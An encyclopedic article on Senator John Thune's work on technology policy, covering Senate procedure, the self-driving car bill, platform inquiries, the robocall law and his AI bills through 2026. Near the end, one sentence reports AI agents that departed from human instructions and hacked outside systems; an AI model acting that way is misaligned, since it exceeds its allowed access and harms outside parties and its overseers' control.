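# John Thune: his career in technology policy as senator, Commerce Committee chairman and Senate Majority Leader

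## Thune's elections and offices, and what each office can do

John Thune (born 1961), a Republican, has represented South Dakota in the United States Senate since January 2005. He chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of Congress's work on technology, from 2015 to 2019. He then served as Republican whip, the second post in the party's Senate leadership, and became Senate Majority Leader on January 3, 2025. In these posts he led hearings and helped write laws on technology, including a 2019 law against illegal robocalls, and later controlled the Senate's schedule while Congress argued over artificial intelligence. Republicans lost their majority in the November 2026 elections. *What Trump has said of John Thune as Senate Minority Leader elected* (Skinner, 2026) reported that they re-elected him as their leader without a contest. He becomes Minority Leader on January 3,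 2027.

### Early career and elections

Thune finished a master's degree in business in 1984. He entered politics the next year, when he went to Washington as a legislative assistant to James Abdnor, a Republican senator from South Dakota. Abdnor lost his seat in 1986 to Tom Daschle, a Democrat whom Thune ran against in 2004. According to a timeline from KTVZ, an Oregon television station, Thune worked at the federal Small Business Administration from 1987 to 1989.

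He then returned to South Dakota, where he was executive director of the state Republican Party until 1991, when Governor George Mickelson appointed him state railroad director. From 1993 to 1996 he headed the South Dakota Municipal League, an association of local governments. The railroad job was the closest to his later work on the Commerce Committee, which also covers transportation.

Thune ran for South Dakota's only seat in the US House of Representatives in 1996. A May poll of the Republican primary had Lieutenant Governor Carole Hillard ahead of him by 69% to 15%, but he beat her 59% to 41%. He won the general election with 58% and was re-elected with more than 70% in both 1998 and 2000. He had promised in 1996 to serve only three terms, and the official biography from the Office of Senator John Thune (2026) records that he kept the promise. He left the House in January 2003. The biography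 names no bill from his House years.

In 2002 Thune ran for the Senate against the Democratic incumbent, Tim Johnson, and lost by 524 votes, or 0.15%. Kurt Evans, a Libertarian candidate, had withdrawn and endorsed Thune, but too late to be removed from the ballot, and Evans received 3,070 votes. Thune did not contest the result.

Two years later he challenged Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader. Daschle had been majority leader until January 2003, and the U.S. Senate's *About Parties and Leadership* lists him as minority leader at the time of the race. Thune and national Republicans called Daschle the "chief obstructionist" of President George W. Bush's agenda and attacked him over filibusters against Bush's judicial nominees. The two sides spent $30 million, more than in any other Senate race that year. Thune won by 4,508 votes, 197,848 to 193,340, and became the first challenger since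 1952 to unseat a Senate party leader.

None of his later elections was close. Nobody ran against him in 2010, and he won with 71.8% in 2016 and 69.6% in 2022.

### The rise to Republican leader

Thune began rising in the party's Senate leadership almost at once. Trent Lott, who became Republican whip in 2007, picked him as chief deputy. In June 2009 Thune took over the Republican Policy Committee, and in January 2012 he became chairman of the Republican Conference, the body of all Republican senators. He held that post, the third-ranking in the leadership, for seven years. For the last four, he also chaired the Commerce Committee, because Republicans had won the Senate majority and the majority party chairs every committee. He became whip in January 2019, when term limits forced John Cornyn of Texas out of the job. He served as majority whip until Democrats took control of the Senate on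 January 20, 2021, then as minority whip for four years.

Thune's conflict with Donald Trump threatened his Senate career. Thune rejected Trump's claim to have won the 2020 presidential election and called his conduct around the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol "inexcusable". Trump urged Kristi Noem, then South Dakota's governor, to run against Thune in the 2022 Republican primary. Noem declined, and Thune, who had seriously considered retiring, ran again. He backed one of Trump's rivals for the 2024 presidential nomination, according to Semafor's *Republican senators elect Thune to lead them into the Trump era*. During 2024 he tried to repair the relationship. According to *Senate Republicans elect John Thune of South Dakota as next majority leader* (Jalonick and Groves, 2024), he visited Trump in Florida, consulted him about his agenda, and told the Associated Press that he saw their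 relationship as a professional one.

The repair mattered because Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, the Republican leader since 2007, was giving up the post. Thune and Cornyn spent the year courting colleagues one by one. The third candidate, Rick Scott of Florida, campaigned in public as the man closest to Trump and won Elon Musk's endorsement. Trump endorsed nobody, but he demanded that the next leader accept recess appointments, which a president makes without a confirmation vote while the Senate is away. Thune replied that all options were on the table. He also promised senators more chances to amend bills on the floor, but he did not join Cornyn in calling for term limits on the leader.

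Republican senators chose their leader by secret ballot on November 13, 2024. Scott was eliminated in the first round, and Thune beat Cornyn 29 to 24 in the second. The meeting was closed, and the count comes from anonymous sources, one in Roll Call's *Thune elected to replace McConnell as next Senate GOP leader* (2024) and several in the account by Jalonick and Groves. Trump congratulated Thune the same day. In *Thune Elected Republican Leader* (2024), a statement from the Office of Senator John Thune, he described his party's senators as "united behind President Trump's agenda". He therefore started the job publicly committed to Trump's program, but his colleagues had elected him, and he needed their votes when he and Trump later disagreed, particularly over Senate procedure.

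### What a chairman, a whip and a leader can do to a bill

Each of Thune's three main posts affects a different stage of a bill's progress. When a senator introduces a bill, the Senate normally sends it to the one committee that handles its main subject. For a bill on telecommunications or consumer technology, that is usually the Commerce Committee. The committee gets far more bills than it can work on, and the chairman chooses which to take up. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, calls this the chief agenda-setting authority in a committee. The simplest way to use it is to leave a bill alone, because a bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsor has to introduce it again.

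A chairman who does want to act has two main tools, hearings and markups. At a hearing, invited witnesses make short statements and answer senators' questions. A hearing does not need a bill, so a chairman can put a company or an agency under public questioning long before anyone has agreed on legislation. At a markup, committee members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The chairman normally picks the starting text, which can be the bill as its sponsor wrote it or a new draft, and other members have to amend that version. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win the committee's vote.

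After a successful markup, the bill goes onto the Senate's calendar, a list of bills the Senate may take up. Many bills never leave the calendar, and the chairman has no power to move them off it.

The whip has no say over the calendar either. The U.S. Senate's *Party Whips* lists the whip's duties as counting heads, rounding up party members for votes and sometimes standing in for the leader. Whips also carry information between leaders and members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Leadership* (2006). For a technology bill, then, the whip mainly tells the leader how many of the party's senators will vote for it and which of them might change their minds. The leader needs that count before giving the bill floor time. A whip can still write bills, and the robocall law dates from Thune's first year in the post. Thune also filled in as leader for several weeks in 2023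 while McConnell was on medical leave.

The majority leader decides which bills the Senate takes up, a large power with little formal basis. The Constitution does not mention the post, which developed by custom from the late 19th century. The leader's power rests on the right of first recognition. When several senators want to speak, the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first, so the leader can always offer a motion or an amendment before anyone else. Any senator may move to take up a bill, according to Legislative Procedure's *What Makes Senate Leaders So Powerful?*, but the others choose to leave such motions to the majority leader.

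First recognition also gives the leader some control over a bill's content. Only a limited number of amendments can be pending at once, so a leader who is recognized first can fill every slot with his own and keep unwelcome proposals from coming to a vote. Senators call this filling the amendment tree. This power matters because Senate amendments usually do not have to concern the subject of the bill. A senator whose technology bill is stuck on the calendar can try to attach it to a bill Congress is bound to pass, such as the annual defense bill, and the majority leader is well placed to help or hinder the attempt.

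A majority leader can therefore stop bills much more easily than he can pass them. He can keep a bill off the floor by not calling it up. To pass one, he usually has to bargain with the minority leader and often with every other senator, whereas House leaders can pass a bill with only their own party's votes. The minority leader has second priority, after the majority leader, when the presiding officer recognizes senators to speak, but does not set the schedule.

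### The filibuster, reconciliation and holds

The bargaining is necessary because of the filibuster, which means most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Senate rules set no time limit on most debates and give a simple majority no way to impose one. *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (Heitshusen and Beth, 2017) defines the filibuster as any use of delaying or obstructive tactics to keep a measure from coming to a vote. Marathon speeches are the best-known kind, but a credible threat to filibuster is usually enough to obstruct a measure.

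The Senate can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. At least 16 senators sign a motion to limit debate, the Senate waits two days of session, and then it votes. If 60 senators agree, debate is limited and then a simple majority decides the final vote. Opponents can force this process twice, first on the motion to take up a bill and again on the bill itself. When the Senate created cloture in 1917, the threshold was two-thirds of those voting, and the Senate lowered it to 60 in 1975. Changes that began in 2013 removed the 60-vote requirement for nominations, so the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture* describes the filibuster as surviving only for legislation.

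Republicans held 53 Senate seats when Thune became leader. Even with all their votes, an ordinary technology bill needed seven more from senators outside the party.

A simple majority could abolish the 60-vote threshold by setting a new precedent, and Trump has pressed Senate Republicans to do so to pass an elections bill. Thune has refused. In 2017 he was one of 61 senators who signed a letter defending the legislative filibuster, and he has called it important to the Senate's role in government. This position is slightly at odds with his 2004 campaign against Daschle, although he complained then about filibusters of nominees, not bills. He also argues that the votes are lacking. Told that Trump believed he had the votes for the elections bill, Thune answered, "That must be a different form of math," according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer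 of North Dakota estimated that another 25 or 30 Republicans oppose abolition but avoid saying so publicly. If that estimate is even roughly right, abolition would have failed even with Thune's support.

The main way around it is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate by simple majority. Congress first adopts a budget resolution with instructions for particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit. The Senate may debate the resulting bill for only 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it. Senators can still offer amendments after that, and they vote on these in quick succession, which gives opponents of a single provision a chance to strike it.

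The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, restricts what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is incidental to its policy aim. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, gives an opinion on the objection, and the provision's supporters need 60 votes to set the rule aside. Most technology regulation is hard to pass under this rule. A safety requirement for AI developers does not by itself change federal spending or revenue, and neither does preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Anyone who wants such a provision in a reconciliation bill has to tie it to federal money, for instance by making it a condition of a grant.

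The Senate passes many bills that have little opposition by unanimous consent. The leader asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes without days of debate. A hold is a senator's notice to the party leader that he or she would object. The Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* explains that holds are not binding and that the majority leader decides whether to honor one and for how long. Leaders usually do, because otherwise they would have to move to take up the bill and perhaps go through the cloture process, using floor time they want for other things.

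A single senator therefore cannot kill a bill that 60 colleagues and the majority leader badly want. The bills most at risk are those that nearly everyone supports but no one treats as a top priority, including many technology bills. Some senators place a hold only to get advance notice of a debate, while others want to force negotiations over the text or stop the bill altogether.

Until 2007 a hold could stay secret even from other senators. Under an order the Senate adopted in 2011 by 92 votes to 4, a senator who sends the leader a written hold is supposed to publish it within two days of session. Senators published only 34 such notices in 2015 and 2016. That is probably a poor measure of how many holds there were, because a senator can also object by telephone or in conversation on the Senate floor.

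## Technology laws and hearings as chairman and whip, 2015 to 2024

As chairman of the Commerce Committee, Thune argued for light-touch regulation, which relies mainly on disclosure, companies' own assessments and voluntary standards, with few government approvals. In May 2016, after questioning Facebook about political bias, he said that "transparency – not regulation – remains the goal" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*). Three days later he told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, "We're not interested in regulating any media platform out there" (Jessen, 2016, *Why This Senator Is Asking Facebook Tough Questions*). He wanted consumers to know a company's policy and how it put together the information they saw.

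Thune also worried that rules for new technologies could keep useful products off the road or the market if they came too early or differed from state to state. But some of his bills set binding duties with fines attached, and one of those became law almost without opposition.

### Net neutrality and wireless spectrum

Thune's first big technology proposal as chairman concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In January 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to regulate broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which Congress wrote for telephone companies. Thune and Fred Upton, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published a draft bill as an alternative. The draft barred providers from blocking lawful websites, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. It also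 barred the FCC from using Title II on broadband or adding net neutrality rules of its own.

The draft was not entirely light-touch, since it contained real prohibitions. Thune was willing to bind the companies as long as Congress wrote the rules and the FCC could not extend them. Democrats objected that the agency would then be unable to deal with unforeseen abuses. The FCC adopted its Title II rules in February 2015 by three votes to two, and the draft never came to a vote. A Republican-led FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. In May 2018, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to restore them, over Thune's objections, but the House did not follow.

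He had more success with the MOBILE NOW Act, which required the Commerce Department and the FCC to identify at least 255 megahertz of spectrum, the radio frequencies that wireless services use, for wireless broadband by the end of 2022. It also gave federal agencies 270 days to decide on applications to put wireless equipment on federal property. It placed few requirements on companies. The committee approved a first version in 2016, but it expired with that Congress. Thune reintroduced it in January 2017, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent that August, and it became law in March 2018 as part of a large spending bill.

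### The AI hearings and the self-driving car bill

Two of the committee's subcommittees held early hearings on artificial intelligence. Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the first, on November 30, 2016, and its witnesses included Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Roger Wicker of Mississippi chaired the second, on machine learning and automated decisions, on December 12, 2017. Both were general introductions to the subject, and neither examined a particular bill.

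The committee's detailed legislative work on AI was about self-driving cars. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat and Thune's main partner on the subject, called them "the moon shot for artificial intelligence and machine learning", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless-car makers want Congress to free them from state safety standards* (2018). He and Thune introduced the AV START Act on September 28, 2017. It covered vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds whose automated systems can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, including vehicles that still need a human ready to take over.

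Thune's committee gave the reasons in its *American Vision for Safer Transportation Through Advancement of Revolutionary Technologies Act* (2017). More than 30 federal safety standards referred to a driver, so a car without a steering wheel or pedals might not be able to comply. No federal standard covered the automated driving system itself, and the committee expected that writing one could take several years. In the meantime, states could make their own rules, and 15 had passed laws on self-driving vehicles that year.

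The committee also argued for automated driving on safety grounds. About 37,000 people died in US vehicle crashes in 2016, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) attributed as many as 94% of crashes to driver error. That figure supports trying the technology, but it does not show how many crashes would be prevented, because automated systems make errors too.

#### Exemptions from safety standards

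The transportation secretary could already exempt a manufacturer from a standard after finding that the exemption was in the public interest and the vehicle comparably safe. The limit was 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. Thune and Peters proposed raising it to 50,000 in the first year. Two Democrats on the committee, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Tom Udall of New Mexico, won an amendment that lowered the proposed caps. The U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2017) includes both sets of caps.

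| Period after enactment | Existing limit | As introduced | As approved in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 2,500 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Second 12 months | 2,500 | 75,000 | 40,000 |
| Each 12 months after that | 2,500 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

Even the reduced cap rose to 32 times the existing limit by the third year, and a manufacturer could ask for more once its exemption had been in place for four years. The committee added requirements that the secretary review the safety of an earlier exemption before renewing or enlarging it, and that the larger exemptions end within ten years.

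#### Safety reports

Each manufacturer would have had to send the Transportation Department a safety evaluation report when it began testing a vehicle, another at least 90 days before selling it, and an update every year. The reports had to explain how the company was handling nine subjects, including cybersecurity, crash protection, data recording, and the vehicle's behavior after a crash damaged its sensors. A senior company official had to certify that the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact, and false reports carried civil penalties. The department would publish the reports within 60 days, with trade secrets removed.

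The secretary could ask for more information but could not stop or delay a sale because of a report's contents. American carmakers already rely on self-certification, in which a company declares that its vehicle meets federal standards and sells it without prior approval. But there was no federal standard for automated driving, so the company would have described its own tests and judged the results itself.

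The new duty was also inexpensive, and the committee expected manufacturers to file such reports even without the law. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the reports and the required cybersecurity plans would together cost tens of millions of dollars over five years. The bill's most expensive mandate, added by Blumenthal and Wicker, was unrelated to automation. It required an alarm in every new passenger car to stop parents from leaving children in the back seat, at a cost of more than $100 million a year.

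#### Preemption of state rules

The original text would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving vehicles unless their rules were identical to a federal standard. The committee narrowed this preemption to the nine subjects of the safety reports. The preemption would have ended on each subject when a federal standard took effect, but existing law would then have barred states from setting a different one, so they could never have set their own standards on those subjects. States would have kept control of traffic law and of the sale and repair of vehicles.

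The bill gave a committee of outside experts five years to recommend federal standards for automated driving, and the secretary then had up to a year to decide whether to begin writing rules. The department could act sooner, but the bill set no deadline for finishing a standard.

#### From unanimous approval to defeat

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on October 4, 2017, with 26 amendments. No senator dissented, and Thune said the vote "underscores the bipartisan desire to move ahead", according to FleetOwner's *Effort to include trucks fails before Senate panel advances autonomous bill* (2017). The House had passed a similar bill the month before. Supporters of the Senate bill had reason to expect a quick floor vote.

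Five Democrats held up the bill: Udall, Blumenthal, Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Dianne Feinstein of California and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York. The first three sat on the Commerce Committee and had won amendments at the markup, but still wanted changes. In a letter of March 14, 2018, which Senator Tom Udall's office (2018) published, the five accepted the idea of a temporary framework but objected that the bill would override state and local rules with no time limit, even if the federal government never wrote standards to replace them. They wanted the preemption to expire, which they thought would also give manufacturers a reason to help regulators finish the standards.

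They also demanded that self-driving cars be no more likely to crash than existing cars and protect people as well in a crash. They wanted the caps on exemptions to apply to each company rather than each model, and companies to file safety reports on partly automated cars. Those cars were already on the road, and federal investigators had linked them to drivers' overreliance on the system. Days after the letter, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

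Uber and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, wrote to the Senate in support of the bill, warning of a "patchwork" of state rules. By July, 29 states had laws on driverless cars, the Los Angeles Times reported. Consumer groups replied that the federal government was not ready to take over. Jack Gillis of the Consumer Federation of America said that the Transportation Department lacked the technical ability to write the standards. If he was right, preemption would have replaced uneven state oversight with very little oversight. Feinstein said she would oppose the bill until its sponsors fixed the problems.

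The five senators lacked the votes to defeat the bill, but they could hold it up by refusing unanimous consent. *Debunking the Dilatory Objections to the AV START Act*, a defense of the bill from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, named all five as blocking it. Peters complained of "constantly moving" goalposts in the Washington Examiner's *Departing Congress leaves self-driving cars without direction*.

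Thune and Peters made a last attempt in December 2018, hoping to attach a revised bill to year-end spending legislation, the route that had worked for MOBILE NOW. Among other changes, a December 3 staff draft made carmakers' privacy policies easier to find (Senate Commerce Committee, 2018). Thune regarded the trial lawyers' lobby as a "big part of the equation" for winning Democrats' support. The lawyers' group, the American Association for Justice, first backed the draft's language on the right to sue and on forced arbitration, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Within the week, after reading the whole draft, the group opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*.

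The Express Tribune reported that negotiators also discussed a clause that would make the law expire after five to seven years. This was close to what the five Democrats had asked for in March, but only days remained in the session. "You can put a nail in that coffin," Thune said on December 19, according to Dodge's *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (2018). Hilary Cain of Toyota called the outcome a missed opportunity, while safety groups celebrated, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018). Thune suggested that the bill might still pass early in 2019, but it did not.

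### Facebook and the large platforms

Thune's dealings with Facebook began with a report on the technology news site Gizmodo on May 9, 2016. In it, unnamed former Facebook workers alleged that staff had kept conservative news out of Facebook's "Trending Topics" list and inserted stories that were not trending. Thune wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the next day.

Facebook had described the list as the product of an objective process. Thune wrote that the company was misleading the public if employees were filtering the list by political viewpoint, in a passage quoted in PBS's *Senate Republicans ask Facebook to explain reports it excluded conservative topics*. He asked who approved the list's content, what guidelines the staff followed, and how Facebook checked that they followed them. He also wanted a list of every story that staff had removed or inserted since January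 2014, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations*.

Critics on the left and the right accused him of government overreach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared Facebook's choice of stories to a newspaper's (EFF, 2016). The Supreme Court had held in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) that the government may not tell a newspaper what to print. The group argued that even with no law for Facebook to obey, a letter from the chairman of a committee that could write one might scare a company out of lawful editorial choices. Opponents also quoted what Thune had said in 2007, when he fought a revival of the Fairness Doctrine, an old rule that made broadcasters air contrasting views. He had said that "the hair stands up on the back of my neck" when officials offer to regulate news media. The Benton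 Institute's *Facebook's Trending Topics Are None of the Senate's Business* urged Facebook to remind him of that statement.

Thune called the letter "a perfectly legitimate line of inquiry" in the Washington Examiner's *Thune defends Facebook probe*. He said private companies could hold whatever views they liked, and he only wanted Facebook's description of the list to match how the company made it. This answers part of the criticism, because asking how a company's product works is ordinary consumer protection. But the letter also asked for every story Facebook's editors had rejected and how many of those were conservative, which is much closer to reviewing the editors' judgment.

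Facebook replied on May 23 that it had found no systematic bias and approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates. It could not rule out isolated acts of bias by individual reviewers, and it promised changes to its procedures. Thune thanked the company and pointed out that people had played a larger part in compiling the list than it had admitted. He proposed no legislation on the list.

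Thune's tone had changed by the time Zuckerberg testified on April 10, 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without their knowledge. Thune and Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, held the joint hearing, at which 44 senators could question Zuckerberg. Thune warned him that members of both parties, who had been willing to let technology companies regulate themselves, might be changing their minds. At a hearing that September with executives from Google, Apple, Amazon and other companies, he said that Congress now had to decide what a federal privacy law should contain, not whether to have one. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed.

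As whip, Thune continued his work on online platforms with two bills. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act of 2019, which he introduced with Blumenthal and others, would have required large platforms to tell users when an algorithm chose what they saw by using data they had not knowingly provided for that purpose, such as their browsing history. Platforms would also have had to let users switch to a version that did not use such data, though it could still have used their search terms and the accounts they chose to follow. The bill exempted smaller companies and did not otherwise restrict how platforms ranked content.

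The PACT Act, which Thune introduced in 2020 with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, would have required more of platforms. They would have had to publish their rules on content, answer complaints within 14 days, explain removals, hear appeals and report regularly on what they took down. The bill would also have changed Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. Under the 2020 version, a large platform would have lost that protection if it failed to remove content within 24 hours of learning that a court had ruled the content illegal. The bill would have regulated how companies ran their services, though not which lawful posts they allowed, four years after Thune had said he had no interest in regulating any media platform. He and his partners reintroduced both bills in later years, but neither became law.

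### The robocall law

Thune acted most forcefully against illegal robocalls, automated calls that often display a false number to hide the caller. In April 2018 his committee subpoenaed Adrian Abramovich, a Florida man whom the FCC accused of making almost 100 million such calls in three months. Thune and Markey introduced the TRACED Act that November and again in January 2019. They worked together on it even though Markey was blocking AV START, the self-driving car bill, during the same weeks.

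Before the Pallone-Thune TRACED Act, the FCC had to send most robocallers a formal warning and could then penalize only later violations, within one year. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Summary of the Pallone-Thune TRACED Act* explains that the new law removed the warning and gave the agency four years to pursue intentional violations. The U.S. Congress' *Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (2019) also added up to $10,000 to the ordinary fine, an amount that Senator John Thune's office (2019) described as applying to each call.

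The other part of the law applied to telephone companies, which had mostly done nothing illegal. It required the FCC to make them adopt call authentication within 18 months. The caller's phone company certifies with a digital signature that the caller has the right to use the number, and the receiving company checks the signature. This makes calls with forged numbers easier to spot and block, but it does not identify fraudsters who use real numbers. Authentication works only on internet-based networks, so the law required companies with older equipment to find other methods.

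The Senate passed the TRACED Act 97 to 1 on May 23, 2019, with only Rand Paul of Kentucky against it. The House passed a combined version 417 to 3 on December 4, and Trump signed it on December 30, according to LegiScan's *Pallone-Thune TRACED Act*. Thune and Senator Ed Markey later got the Senate to pass another provision to help the private groups that trace illegal calls to their source, according to *Senate Passes Markey Amendments to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls*, from Markey's office.

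### When Thune accepted binding duties

Thune's bills on robocalls and self-driving cars both included regulation, but they differed most clearly in the harm they addressed. Illegal robocalls were already common, the callers were breaking the law on purpose, and almost nobody defended them. *Legislation Combatting Unwanted, Illegal Robocalls Passes Senate*, from Senator Dan Sullivan's office, stressed that the tougher penalties applied only to intentional scammers. Most of the dangers of self-driving cars were still to come in 2017, and Thune believed that delay would itself lead to deaths. AV START would have required manufacturers to file reports, but he was content to have them describe their own precautions.

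He also preferred specific duties set by Congress to powers that an agency could expand. The net neutrality draft is the best example, and the platform bills largely fit. The TRACED Act fits less well because it left much of the detail to the FCC. None of these bills required companies to get a new kind of government approval before selling a product, and neither did the AI bill he introduced in 2023.

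The platform bills were probably also partly political, since Republicans had been accusing social media companies of bias for years. But Democrats had their own complaints about the platforms, and Blumenthal and Schatz would have had little reason to sponsor a purely conservative cause.

Of the main bills, only MOBILE NOW and TRACED became law, and strictness toward companies does not explain which bills passed. TRACED included heavy fines and a technical mandate, yet it passed the Senate with one dissenting vote. AV START placed much lighter requirements on manufacturers, and it failed because opponents thought those requirements were too weak and that the bill took power away from the states.

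## Thune's AI bill and the views opposed to it

Thune introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act on November 15, 2023, with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, as his main partner. Like AV START, the bill relied heavily on companies' reports about their own systems. The Commerce Committee, which Democrats then controlled, approved a rewritten version on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan. The bill reached the Senate's calendar that December, about two weeks before the Congress ended, and expired without a floor vote. In 2026 Thune and Klobuchar were rewriting it to deal with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

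### Which systems the 2023 bill covered

The bill sorted AI systems by how people used them. The committee's version, printed with the original in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), had two main categories:

- A high-impact system made decisions, or largely replaced human judgment, about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, government services or insurance.
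- A critical-impact system made or helped make decisions about collecting or analyzing people's biometric data without their consent, running critical infrastructure such as power and water, or criminal justice.

In both cases the use also had to pose a significant risk to safety or violate legal rights. Under Thune's original text, a "significant risk" had to combine severity, intensity, high probability and long duration. The committee loosened this requirement so that a risk of severe or long-lasting harm could qualify by itself.

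Thune's bill categorized AI systems by their use rather than by their abilities. A chatbot that could help someone design a biological weapon would have fallen into neither category unless someone used it for one of the listed purposes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the bill to treat advanced general-purpose systems as critical-impact. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the bill's narrow targeting.

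### One company's duties

Suppose the committee's text had become law, and a company plans to start running software for electric utilities on June 1. The software decides when to switch power lines on and off, and the company built it on a general-purpose model from an AI developer. A failure could cause dangerous blackouts, so the software is a critical-impact system. The company is its "deployer", the party with most of the duties.

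The developer would first have to give the company information about the model's training data, structure, foreseeable risks and permitted uses. By May 2, 30 days before the launch, the company would have to finish a risk assessment describing how it tested the software, tracked risks over time and planned to respond to failures.

The company would then have 90 days to send the commerce secretary a report on the assessment, so the report could arrive on July 31, two months after the launch. The secretary could ask for more information but could not stop a release because of the report's contents. The company would have to update the assessment at least every two years.

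Certification would come later. The secretary would have a year to draw up a three-year plan, with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and other groups. The secretary could issue testing standards only after finishing the plan and taking public comments, and each standard would normally take effect six months to a year after it was issued. Once a standard applied, the company would have to declare that its software complied.

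Thune's original text called this self-certification. The committee dropped the word and told the secretary to plan a way of checking compliance, but the company would still have made the declaration. If the company later found that the software broke a standard, it would have had to tell the secretary, fix the problem and file a report within ten days.

If the company's fix was inadequate, the secretary could fine the company up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product involved, whichever was greater. For an intentional violation, the secretary could also ban the company from deploying the system. The Future of Life Institute wanted to remove companies' chance to fix violations before being penalized and make the maximum fine rise with a company's revenue. It also wanted the secretary to be able to block a system if the company's own report on it showed an unacceptable risk.

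Suppose the company also sells software that rejects job applicants without human review. If the software posed a significant risk or violated applicants' rights, it would be a high-impact system. The company would have to send the secretary a transparency report before deploying it and every year afterwards. The report would cover the system's capabilities, its expected costs and benefits, and the company's methods for managing risk. The bill did not require anyone to publish these reports, and companies could leave out trade secrets and confidential business information.

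The labelling duty applied to social networks and other platforms that host users' own content. A platform that used generative AI to produce content would have to tell users so before they interacted with it. Users could choose to see the notice only the first time. The bill did not require a label on each AI-generated post or image, but it ordered federal research into watermarks and other ways to show where content came from.

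### What changed in the 2026 draft

Thune and Klobuchar negotiated the new draft with Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee. It would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. They would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

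| Subject | Committee text of 2024 | Draft as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring or running a power grid | The most capable models |
| Main duty | Report on risks and certify compliance with standards | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Blocking a system | Only after a violation of the act | When the government considers a model unsafe, subject to challenge in court |
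| State laws | No preemption | States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks |

The commerce secretary could also demand proof of a company's precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

Thune himself described a milder bill. He told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that companies could choose whether to have their models tested before release. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Perhaps the secretary would send auditors only in doubtful cases, or perhaps the negotiators changed the text during the nine days between the articles.

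Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had published no text by mid-September. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. No text appears to have come out by early December, so the details still come from what Thune, Senate aides and lobbyists told reporters.

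### Thune's view of the danger

On September 14, 2026, reporters asked Thune whether AI was an existential threat to humanity. He replied that there were "potential consequential risks", according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). He said guardrails on frontier models made sense to him, but that some people always talk about the worst case. Nine days later he told Kight, "I do think that the threats are real," and added that some people were "doing a lot of fear mongering".

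These statements are compatible. Cruz said the bill was about biological and nuclear threats, and Thune can take those seriously while doubting predictions of human extinction. But which risks he takes seriously affects what the law would cover. Congress was also alarmed that month by reports of AI agents that had departed from human instructions and hacked outside systems. A law written only to stop people from misusing AI to build weapons might do little about such agents.

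Thune also believes that the United States is in a race with China and that AI has a "huge upside". He thinks the race is a reason to keep rules light, but not to go without them. He told reporters that Congress could address the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead".

In 2025, Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* answered the argument from competition by pointing out that China regulated AI more strictly than the United States and had still reportedly cut the American lead from years to months. This is good evidence that a country can regulate AI and advance quickly, although China might have advanced faster without its rules. The article's example was that Chinese chatbots had switched off image recognition during college entrance exams, which is a much smaller burden than holding back a new model.

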